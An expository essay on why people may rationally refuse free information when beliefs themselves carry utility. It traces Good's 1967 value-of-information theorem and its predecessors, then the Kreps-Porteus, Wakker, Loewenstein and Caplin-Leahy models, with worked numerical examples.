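# Utility from beliefs and anticipation as a reason to avoid information

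## Why free information was thought never to hurt, 1931 to 1967

People get pleasure and pain from what they believe as well as from what happens to them. Someone waiting for a biopsy result may spend weeks in dread, and someone who has booked a holiday may enjoy looking forward to it almost as much as the trip. Economists use the term belief-based utility for satisfaction or distress that comes directly from a person's beliefs, rather than from what those beliefs lead the person to do. When it comes from feelings about the future, such as dread, anxiety, hope or savouring, they call it anticipatory utility.

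Utility from beliefs and anticipation challenges a well-known result in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose under uncertainty. In 1967 the British mathematician I. J. Good published a short proof that an agent who maximises expected utility, and who learns in the standard way, never expects to lose by receiving free information before a decision. Free information is true information that takes no money, time or effort to obtain. As advice, Good's theorem implies that a person who turns down a free and useful medical test is making a mistake. But if a belief can itself hurt, the refusal might be rational. The first step in deciding which view is right is to examine what Good and his predecessors proved and what they assumed.

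### Degrees of belief, expected utility and a forecast

Good worked in the Bayesian tradition, in which beliefs come in degrees. A person who is 30 per cent sure it will rain has a credence, or subjective probability, of 0.3 in rain. The utility of an outcome is a number that represents how much the person values it. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the person's credence in that outcome. On this theory, a rational agent picks an act with the highest expected utility.

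Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, explains the theorem with a walker who can check the forecast before deciding whether to take an umbrella to the shops. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose she values a dry walk without an umbrella at 10, a walk with an umbrella at 8 whatever the weather, and a soaking at 0. Her credence in rain is 0.3. Carrying the umbrella then has an expected utility of 8, and leaving it at home has 0.7 × 10 = 7, so without a forecast she carries it.

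Suppose she now hears the forecast. She thinks that out of 100 days like this one, 30 would be wet. The forecaster would announce rain on 40 of the 100 days, 24 of them wet, and dry weather on the other 60, 6 of them wet. Under Bayes' rule, also called conditionalisation, her new credence in rain must equal the credence she already had in rain given that announcement. Her credence therefore becomes 24/40, or 0.6, if the forecaster announces rain, and 6/60, or 0.1, if the forecaster announces dry weather. Her credence before the forecast is called the prior, and her credence afterwards is called the posterior.

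The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how likely each is, is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3, which is the prior. The two always match because every wet day falls under one announcement or the other. Mathematicians call the general rule the law of iterated expectations. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* points out that, as a consequence, nobody can devise a search for evidence that will on average raise their confidence in a claim.

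She can expect to choose better if she listens to the forecast. If the forecaster announces rain, she takes the umbrella and gets 8. If the forecaster announces dry weather, she leaves the umbrella behind, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Her expected utility from listening is therefore 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 9 = 8.6. She would have had 8 without listening, so the forecast is worth 0.6 to her.

On some days she would have done better not to listen. On 6 days in 100 the forecaster announces dry weather, she leaves the umbrella at home and it pours. She loses 8 units of utility on each of those days, 48 in all. On 54 days she gains 2 units from having her hands free, 108 in all. The net gain is 60 units over 100 days, or the same 0.6 per day as before. Pettigrew stresses that evidence can be true and still mislead, and that the theorem is therefore less obvious than it looks. The theorem concerns the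 average over everything the agent might learn, judged by the agent's prior credences.

### The proof

Let V(p) be the expected utility of the best available act when the agent's credence is p. For the walker, V(p) is the larger of 8 and 10 − 10p. On a graph, taking the umbrella gives a flat line at height 8, and going without it gives a line that falls from 10 to 0. The lines cross at p = 0.2, and V follows the falling line up to that point and the flat line after it.

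A curve like this, which never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, is convex. V is convex in every decision problem of this kind because each act's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the agent's credence, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upwards. With more than two possible states of the world, the lines become flat surfaces and the same reasoning holds.

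A straight line joining the walker's two possible positions after the forecast, V(0.1) = 9 and V(0.6) = 8, has a height of 8.6 at the prior of 0.3, where V itself is 8. The gap of 0.6 is the value of the forecast. Because V is convex, such a gap is never negative, which proves the theorem. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms gets the general result in the same way from Jensen's inequality, the standard result that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average.

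Writing the argument out in full makes it easier to see later which step fails. The utility of act a in state s is u(a, s), and the expected utility of a at belief p is U(a, p). The agent starts at prior p and will move to one of the posteriors q₁, q₂, … with probabilities π₁, π₂, …. The best act at the prior is a*.

1. After message k the best act is at least as good as a*, since a* is still available: V(qₖ) ≥ U(a*, qₖ).
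2. Averaging over the messages gives Σ πₖV(qₖ) ≥ Σ πₖU(a*, qₖ).
3. For a fixed act, expected utility is linear in belief, so the right-hand side equals U(a*, Σ πₖqₖ).
4. The average posterior is the prior, so this equals U(a*, p), which is V(p).

The agent strictly gains if there is some chance that a message will make another action better than a*. If no message could change the choice, the information is non-instrumental, and the agent neither gains nor loses by receiving it.

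Ahmed and Salow illustrate the same argument in *Don't Look Now*. In their example, the US government wants to maximise total income and can either impose one tax regime on the whole country or pick the best regime for each State separately. Picking State by State can't lower the total, because the government could always keep the national regime in each State. Each State stands for a possible message.

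### From Hosiasson to Good

The people who first proved versions of this result were mostly trying to explain why anyone should prefer a probability based on a lot of evidence to one based on a little. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the question in a 1914 book by the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad and again in John Maynard Keynes's *Treatise on Probability* of 1921, where Keynes admitted he found it highly perplexing. It is a puzzle for anyone who thinks, as Keynes did, that probability is a logical relation between a claim and a body of evidence, because a claim's probability on little evidence is then just as correct as its probability on a lot of evidence.

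Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, published an answer in January 1931. She compared two people making the same long series of bets, one of whom knows more about each event. Torsell illustrates her argument with a bag of coins in which red ones land heads with chance 0.8, blue ones with chance 0.3, and the average chance is one half. If those are the only colours, two coins in five must be red. Before each toss, a bettor stakes one unit at even odds on heads or tails. A bettor who can't see the colour expects to gain nothing. One who can see it backs heads on red coins, expecting to gain 0.6, and tails on blue coins, expecting to gain 0.4, which averages 0.48 a toss. Hosiasson's result covered only repeated bets of this type, and Torsell points out that she made some assumptions about frequencies that she didn't need. Her core reasoning is the same as Good's. She never saw his paper,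 because the Gestapo murdered her in Vilnius in 1942.

Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had reached this result slightly earlier, in two manuscript pages that he never published. He died in January 1930, and Skyrms came across the pages in 1986. Ramsey argued that the value of the best act is strictly convex in the probability of an unknown proposition. He then considered evidence that shifts that probability without settling whether the proposition is true, as the forecast does for the walker, and drew the diagram with the gap marked.

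The statistician David Blackwell developed the idea in a way that economists still follow. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he asked when one source of information is better than another for everybody, whatever decision they face. According to QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, the better source spreads the agent's posteriors more widely around the same average. An equivalent test is whether someone could reproduce the worse source by adding random noise to the better one. Receiving no information is the extreme case, in which the posterior never moves from the prior.

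L. J. Savage proved a version of the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the book that gave expected utility theory its standard modern form. He also gave the informal argument that most people remember. An agent who makes an observation can still do anything that was possible without it, because "the person is free to ignore the observation" (quoted in Wheeler, *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*).

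Good wrote his three-page paper of 1967 in reply to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had revived the old puzzle at a conference in 1957 with the example of a bet on a racehorse. Good argued that a rational agent wants more evidence because it leads, in expectation, to better choices. He added that consulting evidence one already has is a kind of observation, so the same proof gives a reason to use all of it. Torsell reports that Good took some satisfaction in making a connection that seventeen distinguished philosophers of science had missed.

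### What the proof takes for granted

The proof is valid, so anyone with a counterexample has to reject a premise. Philosophers have found several to reject.

Skyrms lists some assumptions that Good left unstated. Making the observation must not change the state of the world or the options. Skyrms's example comes from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that they will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. A compulsive loser, who learns correctly and then deliberately picks the worst option, has good reason to stay ignorant. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, shows that an agent who is merely unsure of updating correctly can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information.

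Exactly one of the possible messages must also be true in each state of the world. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock face with 60 unmarked positions and a single hand. A glance tells the viewer only that the hand is at some position or one of its two neighbours. If the hand points at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the viewer's credence in "even" rises to two thirds, and paying 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on "even" looks attractive, but the bet loses because 53 is odd. If the hand points at an even number, the viewer bets on "odd" and also loses. Someone who knows all this in advance should decline to look. As Ahmed and Salow acknowledge, it is disputable whether evidence from a glance works this way, but the example shows that the result depends on the premise.

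Free information can also hurt someone when other people know she has it. Wheeler discusses a two-player game, due to the economist Martin Osborne, in which a player gets 2 if everyone knows she is ignorant, but at most 1.5 if her opponent knows she is informed. She gets less because the opponent plays differently.

In all these cases the agent cares about ordinary outcomes such as money and matches, and the problem lies in how the agent learns, how the agent acts or what the other players do. Belief-based utility conflicts with a different premise of Good's proof, that utility is a function u(a, s) of the agent's act and the state of the world. Under that premise, what the agent knows affects utility only by changing which act the agent picks.

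Suppose the walker also feels gloomier the more likely she thinks rain is. Savage's remark no longer covers her. She can ignore an announcement of rain by doing whatever she would have done without it, but she can't choose to return to a credence of 0.3 once she has reached 0.6, so she still feels gloomier. In the longhand proof, Step 1 still holds because the old act is still available, but Step 3 fails. If utility is u(a, s, p), p enters the calculation twice, as the weight on each state and inside the utility. Expected utility for a fixed act is generally no longer a straight line in p, so its average over the posteriors need not equal its value at the prior.

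### The taxi driver and the mystery play

The decision theorists Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld gave an example of this in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008). A passenger is on the way to see a mystery play, and the taxi driver threatens to reveal the ending. The information is true and takes no effort to receive, but the passenger would pay the driver to keep quiet. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* represents such preferences with a utility function that has the agent's "knowledge base" as one of its arguments. The same evening at the play can then have a different utility for a passenger who knows the ending than for one who doesn't.

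The example is unusually clean because the passenger will watch the play regardless, so knowing the ending has no practical use that could offset the harm, and because no ending counts as bad news. Suppose there are two suspects, the butler and the niece, and the passenger thinks each is equally likely to have done it. If the evening is worth 10 with suspense and 4 without it, its value drops from 10 to 4 whichever suspect the driver names. A plot of utility against the passenger's credence that the butler did it is low at both ends and high in the middle.

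Fear of bad news works differently, because the news might be good. Suppose the walker's mood adds a term to her utility that depends only on p, her credence in rain, and not on which act she chooses. If the term is −5p, her mood is worth −1.5 at the prior. After the forecast it will be worth −3 with probability 0.4 or −0.5 with probability 0.6, which again averages −1.5. By the law of iterated expectations, the expected gain from good news exactly offsets the expected loss from bad news. Disliking bad news is therefore not enough to make a person avoid information.

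The result changes if the mood term is curved, for example −10p². Her mood is then worth −0.9 at the prior, −3.6 after an announcement of rain and −0.1 after an announcement of dry weather. Bad news lowers it by 2.7, while good news raises it by only 0.8. On average her mood falls to −1.5, a loss of 0.6, which happens to cancel the practical value of the forecast. If she minds twice as much, with a term of −20p², the average loss is 1.2. This exceeds the 0.6 she gains from better decisions, so she does better not to hear the forecast.

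A function that bends downwards like this, lying on or above the straight line between any two of its points, is concave. The link between curvature and attitude to information is general:

| Shape of utility as a function of belief | Attitude to information |
|---|---|
| Convex | Wants it, or at worst doesn't mind it |
| Straight | Indifferent |
| Concave | Averse, or at best doesn't mind it |

The practical part, V, is always convex, which is Good's theorem. An agent who also has feelings about beliefs adds a second function, and whether the agent wants information depends on the shape of the total. If the second function is convex too, the agent will want even useless information. If it is concave enough, the agent will refuse useful information. If the total is convex in some places and concave in others, the agent will welcome some messages and avoid others. Economists call an agent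 information-averse if they prefer less information to more, other things equal. David Kreps and Evan Porteus used the same connection between curvature and the desire for information in 1978 to describe people who care when uncertainty ends.

### Does the theorem fail, or does it not apply?

One could say that Good's theorem fails for people like the taxi passenger, who have coherent preferences, update by Bayes' rule and maximise expected utility, but will still pay to avoid information that costs nothing to obtain. One could also say that the theorem holds and the information was not free. Wheeler reports that Bayesians have traditionally answered supposed exceptions in this second way, by arguing that they involve a hidden cost of learning and that the agent faces an ordinary trade-off once that cost is made explicit. Ahmed and Salow build this reply into their definition of "free", which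 rules out anything the agent considers a cost, surely including a spoiled evening.

Good's wording doesn't settle the matter. In the passage that Wheeler quotes, Good requires that the "cost of collecting and using this evidence" be small enough to ignore. The passenger spends nothing to collect the ending and never uses it, but is hurt by knowing it.

The defenders of the theorem are right about the mathematics. The theorem is a conditional statement whose conditions the passenger doesn't satisfy, so no example of this kind could refute it. Skyrms notes the condition that fails here, which is that the acts available after the observation must be equivalent in their consequences to the acts available before it. Watching the play with the ending known differs from watching it in suspense. Once the description of the outcome includes suspense, the example is no longer strange under expected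 utility theory. The economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy later took the same approach in their model of psychological expected utility, which counts mental states among the prizes.

Still, the hidden-cost reading concedes more than it seems to. Unlike the price of a newspaper, the cost of a belief depends on what the news turns out to be. For the walker with the −10p² term, it is 2.7 after one announcement and −0.8 after the other. The expected cost depends on the curvature of her feelings and on how far the forecast is likely to change her belief, so an observer has to know both before judging whether information is free for her. The practical advice people took from the theorem, never to refuse information that has no price, is wrong for her whether or not her feelings count as a cost. Both descriptions lead to the same prediction about what she will do, so the choice between them is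 largely about what "free" should mean. But the choice does matter to anyone who wants to call her irrational, because a critic who accepts her feelings as a cost can no longer cite Good's theorem against her.

The walker is also dynamically consistent, which means that she will later want to carry out the plan she now thinks best. Many economists call this time consistency. If she overhears the forecast by accident, she takes the umbrella after an announcement of rain and leaves it after an announcement of dry weather, just as she would have wanted beforehand. Wheeler notes a related condition in Good's principle, which assumes that the agent's preferences over consequences stay the same and that the agent is certain of maximising expected utility later. Dynamically inconsistent agents may avoid information for a different reason, which is to keep a later self from acting on it in a way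 the present self would regret.

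## Preferences about when uncertainty is resolved, 1978 to 1998

A smoker who wants to quit may avoid reading about the exact risks because she fears that they are lower than she thinks and that her later self will use them as an excuse. The economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus developed a theory that shows why people may also refuse free and useful information without any such conflict between their present and later selves.

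In *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, Kreps and Porteus (1978) set out axioms for the choices of someone who cares about when uncertainty is resolved as well as the outcome. No single utility function over the payoffs can represent such choices, because the person may value two prospects with the same payoffs and probabilities differently if their uncertainty is resolved at different times.

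### Lotteries with dates

In decision theory, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A temporal lottery also records when the agent will learn the outcome. Pope and Selten (2010), in *Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory*, give the example of a business opportunity that someone must accept or decline today and that will bring a gain or a loss at time 10. She might learn which it will be at time 1 or only at time 9. If she learns early that she will gain, she can borrow against the money, and if she learns early that she will lose, she can start cutting back. Someone who pays two dollars for a one-in-a-million chance of a million dollars may prefer to find out late, because most of what she has bought is hope, which an early draw would end.

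According to Pope and Selten, Kreps and Porteus were mainly thinking about how people plan their spending over time. But their theory also covers people with nothing to plan. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, describe an employee waiting to hear about a promotion that would raise her salary several years from now. Early news lets her start spending if she can borrow. But she may still want the news early when she has no savings and can't borrow, even though it changes nothing she does. Ergin and Sarver call this an intrinsic preference about timing.

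Kőszegi (2010), in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, gives a compact two-period version of the theory. In simplified notation, the agent's earlier self values her situation at

value = E[h(X)].

Here X is the expected payoff of her best available act, given what she has learned by the end of the first period, and h is an increasing function. The outer expectation E is over what she might learn by then. If the news comes early, she applies h to each possible result and then averages, whereas if it comes late, she averages first and then applies h. When h is a straight line, the order makes no difference and she is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

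### An heir who would rather wait

Suppose an aunt has left the agent either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. The family will read the will in a year, but the solicitor offers to tell the agent now. Let h be the square root. Her value is ½√0 + ½√100 = 5 if she hears now and √50, or about 7.07, if she waits. A sure 25 in a year's time is also worth √25 = 5 to her, so she would accept it in place of an inheritance she had to hear about now, even though it is half the expected inheritance of 50.

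In another version of the example, the heir can act on the information. If she knows the money is coming, she can arrange a purchase that raises its value to 120. If she arranges the purchase and then inherits nothing, she loses 40.

- Uninformed, she expects ½ × 120 − ½ × 40 = 40 from arranging the purchase and 50 from leaving it alone, so she leaves it alone.
- Informed, she arranges the purchase if the money is coming and does nothing if it isn't. She gets 120 or 0, which averages 60.

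The information is free and raises her expected payoff from 50 to 60, so by Good's theorem an agent who cared only about payoffs would take it. The heir's value from hearing now is ½√120, or about 5.48, which is still below the 7.07 from waiting, so she asks the solicitor to keep quiet. A more profitable purchase would not change her mind. If it raised the inheritance to 140, hearing now would be worth only 5.92. Above 140, she would do better to arrange the purchase without being told, and waiting would still be worth more.

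The reason is that the square root rises steeply at first and then flattens. Bad news takes her from √50 to 0, a loss of 7.07, while good news takes her from √50 to √120, a gain of 3.88. The information does have practical value, but that value comes where the curve is nearly flat, so it adds little.

This preference is closely related to ordinary risk aversion. If the uncertainty will end late, the heir is indifferent between a sure 50 and an even chance of 0 or 100, so she is neutral about risk. If it will end early, she treats the same gamble as no better than a sure 25. Her aversion to information is the difference between these two attitudes to risk.

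This link causes problems in applied work. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) explain in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* that economists using these models cannot change the attitude to timing without also changing the attitudes to risk and to saving. Economists who choose parameter values to fit asset prices therefore also end up assuming a preference for early or late news. Kubler and colleagues cite a calculation by Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014) that consumers in one well-known model of this type would give up about 30 per cent of their lifetime consumption to have all risk resolved early, even though they could do nothing with the knowledge. Such a strong preference is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to infer how people feel about information from how they invest.

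### Why her later self agrees

The heir turns down information that would make her richer on average. If she heard the news anyway, she and her later self would agree about what to do with it. To prove this, suppose message k will arrive with probability πₖ, and let a plan assign an act to each message.

1. After message k, the later self picks the act with the highest expected payoff. Call that payoff Xₖ.
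2. The earlier self values a plan at Σ πₖh(Yₖ), where Yₖ is the expected payoff, after message k, of the act that the plan assigns to it.
3. No act beats the best one, so Yₖ ≤ Xₖ. Because h is increasing, h(Yₖ) ≤ h(Xₖ) for every message.
4. The sum is therefore largest when Yₖ = Xₖ throughout, which is what the later self will do anyway.

The heir avoids information even though she is dynamically consistent. If the solicitor tells her anyway that the money is coming, she arranges the purchase, as she would have wanted in advance. Her earlier self would therefore pay nothing for the power to bind her later self.

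Her aversion to information depended only on the curvature of h, which is concave. The proof of consistency does not use that curvature and relies instead on h being increasing. An agent can therefore be averse to information without being consistent, or consistent without being averse. For example, consistency fails if h rises up to 100 and falls after that, as it might for someone who hates having high expectations. Her earlier self would then want her to skip the purchase even if she knew the money was coming, but her later self would go ahead with it.

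The agreement is easier to see if we suppose that the heir could still arrange the purchase at the start of the second period, and that the solicitor offered to tell her then. Her later self would accept, because knowing raises her expected payoff to 60. Her earlier self would be pleased, because √60 is 7.75, which is better than 7.07. Both want her to spend the first period in ignorance and to find out in time to act. If that later offer isn't available, she may look back and notice that she would have done better on average by listening, but she knew this when she refused and accepted it to have the year she preferred.

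This is to be expected, since Kreps and Porteus assumed time consistency from the start, as Kőszegi points out. The example also shows that this assumption doesn't limit how strongly the agent may dislike early news.

### Wanting information without expected utility

Kreps and Porteus use expected utility twice, once for what the agent might learn and once for what is still uncertain afterwards. In *Intrinsic Preference for Information* (1998), Grant, Kajii and Polak drop both expected utility and recursivity, the rule that the agent values each possible piece of news by what can follow it and then combines those values.

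Grant and colleagues worked from a geometric analogy between information and risk. A riskier gamble spreads a person's possible wealth more widely around the same average, and a source that is more informative in Blackwell's sense does the same to her posteriors. A posterior contains a probability for every outcome, so it resembles a bundle of goods more than a single sum of money. They therefore characterised information-loving agents, who want information for its own sake, by a substitution property analogous to a liking for risks over several goods at once.

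For smooth preferences they found a second test, which extends the rule about curvature. That rule uses a single function of the agent's beliefs, but without expected utility no single function represents the agent's preferences everywhere. Near any given source of information, though, one such function, called a Gateaux derivative, approximates them, much as a straight line approximates a short stretch of a curve. The agent is information-loving when these derivatives are convex. So the curvature rule doesn't depend on expected utility, though the function may differ from one source of information to another.

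Grant, Kajii and Polak (2000) showed in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Non-expected Utility Models* that, for agents who never dislike learning news early, the recursive forms of the two most widely used alternatives to expected utility almost reduce to the Kreps–Porteus model. However, their 1998 article includes an example of a recursive agent who likes information and does not maximise expected utility.

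### Wakker's route to the same refusal

That example seems to contradict a result from ten years earlier. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argued that anyone who never declines free information must satisfy the independence axiom, the condition that separates expected utility from alternative theories. Under independence, a person who prefers lottery B to lottery A also prefers a one-in-four chance of playing B to a one-in-four chance of playing A, provided she gets the same thing in the other three cases.

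An invented example illustrates the argument. A woman prefers 3,000 for certain (B) to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 (A), but she also prefers a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. The second pair is A and B with a one-in-four chance of getting to play and nothing otherwise, so her preferences violate independence. Before she chooses between the second pair, someone offers to tell her whether she will get to play.

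If she accepts and the answer is yes, she will take the certain 3,000. She can foresee this, so accepting amounts to choosing a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. She prefers the 20 per cent chance of 4,000, which she can have if she declines, so she declines. Wakker stresses that fear of the truth plays no part in her decision.

Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”*, showed that the refusal of information depends on a single event deciding whether either lottery is played. If each lottery had its own dice roll, a person who knew both results could pick whichever had come up well, and so might be glad to know. Wakker replied that he had only claimed that someone who violates expected utility would refuse information in some situations.

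The conflict with Grant and colleagues disappears if the agent can care about when uncertainty is resolved. Wakker treats a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 as the same prospect whether the uncertainty is resolved in one step or two. An agent with intrinsic preferences about timing treats these as different prospects. She can therefore violate the independence axiom and still welcome all information, or, like the heir, maximise expected utility at each date and still refuse some information.

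Wakker's agent and the heir both turn down free information, but only Wakker's agent does so because she expects to abandon her plan. She would like to commit to playing A, but knows that she will switch to B once she hears that she can play. A binding promise to play A would remove her objection to being told. The heir would still object just as much, because no promise about the purchase can raise her value from hearing now above 5.48. In principle, an experimenter could tell the two motives apart by offering the information together with a way to commit. Wakker can describe dynamic consistency as more or less equivalent to independence, but that equivalence requires an agent who, unlike the heir, doesn't care about timing, which is why Chew and Epstein (1989) report that consistency alone does not imply expected utility.

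Wakker deliberately excluded feelings about information. His argument requires that receiving the information not change the agent's needs and desires, and he thought that anyone who fears bad news should include that fear in the description of the problem. In the same set of commentaries, the economist David Kelsey tested this with the example of a gene that would kill its carrier at around the age of 40. Kelsey might decline a test for it, even if the result could not affect anything he did, because he would not want to live for years knowing that it would kill him. Wakker answered that Kelsey should be indifferent if the knowledge affected no future action or utility, and that he suspected Kelsey of having different utilities before and after the test. Wakker was probably right about that, but his answer implies that Kelsey's refusal is reasonable once the dread is counted, and it does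 not explain how to count it.

### What the formula leaves out

The Kreps–Porteus formula would allow Kelsey to refuse. Suppose a normal life has a value of 100 and an early death 36, the chances are even, and h is the square root. Knowing is then worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8, and not knowing is worth √68, or about 8.25. With the same h, the woman with the lottery ticket prefers a late draw, because an immediate draw is worth a millionth of √1,000,000, or 0.001, while a late one is worth √1 = 1. The function h does not distinguish his wish to avoid dread from her wish to keep hoping.

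We also can't tell from h whether a person has any feeling about her beliefs at all. Ergin and Sarver prove, for a broad class of preferences, that a liking for early news can always be read as the result of some action that the observer can't see, such as buying furniture to match a future income or preparing oneself mentally. Kreps and Porteus had offered a similar reading of their own model in 1979. As in Good's proof, each hidden action gives a straight line, so the resulting h is convex. Hidden actions make information more useful, so they can never produce a concave h and can't explain the heir. Refusing free information is therefore better evidence of a feeling about beliefs than being eager for it, provided that the person agrees with the choices her later self would make.

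A more serious limitation is that the agent's beliefs about the future matter only through one number, her best expected payoff, so the model can represent good and bad news but not suspense. It can't explain, for example, why the taxi passenger doesn't want to hear the end of the mystery play. She doesn't mind whether the butler or the niece did it, so both endings have the same payoff, X is the same whatever the driver tells her, and no choice of h can make her prefer not to be told. The results of an experiment by Gul, Natenzon and colleagues (2024) are also hard to reconcile with the model. Their subjects preferred to learn gradually whether they had won when bad news would be decisive and good news inconclusive.

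Pope and Selten raise a different objection, which seems wrong when applied to the two-period formula. They argue that timing should matter less as an outcome becomes nearly certain, and that the Kreps–Porteus theory can't allow for this. But with a 99 per cent chance of inheriting 100, the heir's value is 9.90 if she hears now and 9.95 if she waits, and at 100 per cent both are 10. The objection would hold against a theory that averaged utilities for both early and late news, but the heir's value for late news is the square root of the average inheritance.

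Finally, the formula doesn't specify when the agent feels better or worse. The heir's 7.07 might measure how pleasant her year of waiting is, or it might only reflect which option she picks. Kőszegi observes that most models of this kind start from preferences about timing and don't represent anticipation itself. That may be enough to predict a single choice. But working out whether a longer wait would make the dread worse, or whether a doctor should volunteer a result, requires knowing what the patient feels and when. Caplin and Leahy later tried to represent these feelings by making them part of what the agent chooses between.

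## Anxiety and savouring enter the utility function, 1987 to 2001

In the early 1960s psychologists asked people when they would like to receive an unavoidable electric shock. Cook and Barnes (1964), in *Choice of Delay of Inevitable Shock*, found that subjects would take a larger shock at once rather than a smaller one after a wait. In a later, similar experiment with delays of up to 15 seconds, 11 of the 20 subjects chose an immediate shock almost every time. Economists usually assume that people discount the future, which implies that they should put pain off, not accept more of it to have it sooner. The subjects' choices make sense if waiting for a shock is itself unpleasant.

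Economists once took it for granted that anticipation affects utility. Loewenstein recalls in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption* (1987) that Jeremy Bentham counted the pleasures and pains of anticipation as part of utility, and that the Victorian economist W. S. Jevons thought they explained most of people's behaviour in storing goods for the future. Their successors largely dropped the idea. An early modern attempt to put beliefs back into the utility function was George Akerlof and William Dickens's *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). In their model, workers in a dangerous industry would rather believe that the job is safe, and they choose their beliefs accordingly, at the risk of neglecting precautions. The heir with the unread will, by contrast, has to believe whatever her evidence supports and can choose only which evidence to receive.

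### Savouring and dread under certainty

Loewenstein asked 30 undergraduates for the most they would pay now to get a kiss from the film star of their choice, to avoid a non-lethal electric shock, and to gain or avoid losing various sums of money. He told them to assume that each event was certain and would happen either immediately or after a delay of three hours to ten years.

Respondents treated money as the textbooks predict, offering less the further off it was. On average, though, they would pay 1.78 times as much for a kiss in three days as for one now, and 0.64 times as much for a kiss in ten years. To avoid a shock, they would pay 1.01 times as much if it was three days away as if it was immediate, 1.23 times as much if it was a year away, and 1.84 times as much if it was ten years away. These averages are rough. The standard error for the three-day kiss is almost 0.5, so the survey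 can't establish that three days was the delay respondents liked most. The payments were also hypothetical.

Loewenstein also asked students how much they would need to be paid, immediately, to spend three hours cleaning 100 hamster cages. On average, they wanted $30 to do it in the next week and $37 to do it in a year's time. Discounting predicts that they would ask for less for the later date, but only two of the 37 respondents did. Dread is one explanation, though some students may have disliked committing a year ahead.

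Loewenstein's model adds a feeling of anticipation to every moment before the event. For a brief event that is worth U and happens at time T, the feeling at an earlier time t is αUe^(−δ(T−t)), where α measures how vivid the event is and δ how quickly the feeling fades with distance. If r is the ordinary discount rate, the value today is

value = U × [e^(−rT) + α(e^(−rT) − e^(−δT))/(δ − r)].

The term e^(−rT) represents the value of the event itself, which falls with delay. The remaining term is the accumulated anticipation, which is zero if the event happens now and at first grows with the wait. For a brief pleasure, a short delay raises the total whenever α is greater than r, because savouring then adds more than discounting takes away. The condition is harder to meet for pleasures that last, so people are more likely to save a good bottle of champagne than to postpone buying a comfortable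 bed.

Suppose, with invented daily rates, that r is 0.05, α is 0.2 and δ is 0.5. A kiss worth 1 today is worth most, about 1.15, if it comes in two and a half days, and about 1 again if it comes in a week. A shock has the same values with the sign reversed: −1 today, −1.15 in two and a half days and −0.72 in a fortnight. The person would therefore rather have the shock today than tomorrow, but would put it off for a fortnight if she could. Loewenstein sees this pattern in people who avoid the dentist for as long as possible and then, when a reminder card arrives, ask for the first appointment. The model fits the students' answers about the shock less well. It predicts that a shock eventually matters less the further away it is, but the students would pay the most to avoid one ten years away, perhaps because they imagined ten years of dread.

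### Mental states as prizes

Loewenstein's model has no uncertainty, so we can't use it to predict whether a person would want to know what is coming. In *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, Caplin and Leahy (2001) extended the approach to people who are uncertain about the future. They could cite evidence such as Averill and Rosenn's experiments with warnings of shocks and Caryn Lerman's studies of genetic testing.

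Their main step in psychological expected utility was to define the prizes in a lottery as states of mind, instead of the physical outcomes, such as money or health, used in ordinary expected utility theory. The two-period model works as follows.

1. In the first period the agent receives a physical outcome z₁ and faces a lottery l over what will happen in the second.
2. A function φ converts these into a mental state, m₁ = φ(z₁, l). She may be comfortable, for instance, but anxious about tomorrow.
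3. In the second period she learns the result of the lottery and receives an outcome z₂. This produces a mental state too, but one without anticipation, because nothing remains to anticipate.
4. Viewed from the first period, the whole is worth u₁(m₁) + E[u₂(z₂)].

The expectation E covers only the second term. While she waits she is in a single mental state, whichever outcome the lottery later produces.

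Unlike the Kreps–Porteus formula, φ can depend on the lottery in any way, so it can represent suspense. The taxi passenger can feel pleasant suspense when the butler and the niece are equally likely suspects, and boredom when she is sure which one is guilty. The model also separates how she feels while waiting from how much she values the outcome, whereas the Kreps–Porteus h combines the two.

In *Anticipatory Utility*, a page about his work, Caplin recalls that many theorists objected to this because they thought it was against the rules to model forces such as fear, which affect choices only indirectly. He thought the same argument would rule out modelling utility and beliefs. He had a point, since economists don't observe those directly either, but they had long experience of inferring utility from choices and no comparable method for φ.

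Caplin (2011), in *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, uses a medical example to show when such an agent wants information. An incurable disease may begin in ten years, and p is the patient's credence that she will escape it. The prizes are pairs, each made up of a belief and an outcome. If she turns out to be healthy, the pair is worth ap + 1 − a, and if she turns out to be ill it is worth bp, since even a false hope makes the intervening years better. Weighting these by p and 1 − p gives

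K(p) = (a − b)p² + (1 − a + b)p.

A test that is equally likely to raise or lower her credence by d changes her expected value by (a − b)d². If a is 0.3, b is 0.5 and the test moves her credence from 0.6 to either 1 or 0.2, taking it lowers her expected value by 0.032. She refuses the test because she gains more from optimism if she is going to be ill than if she is going to be healthy, and an accurate test makes people who are going to be ill less optimistic.

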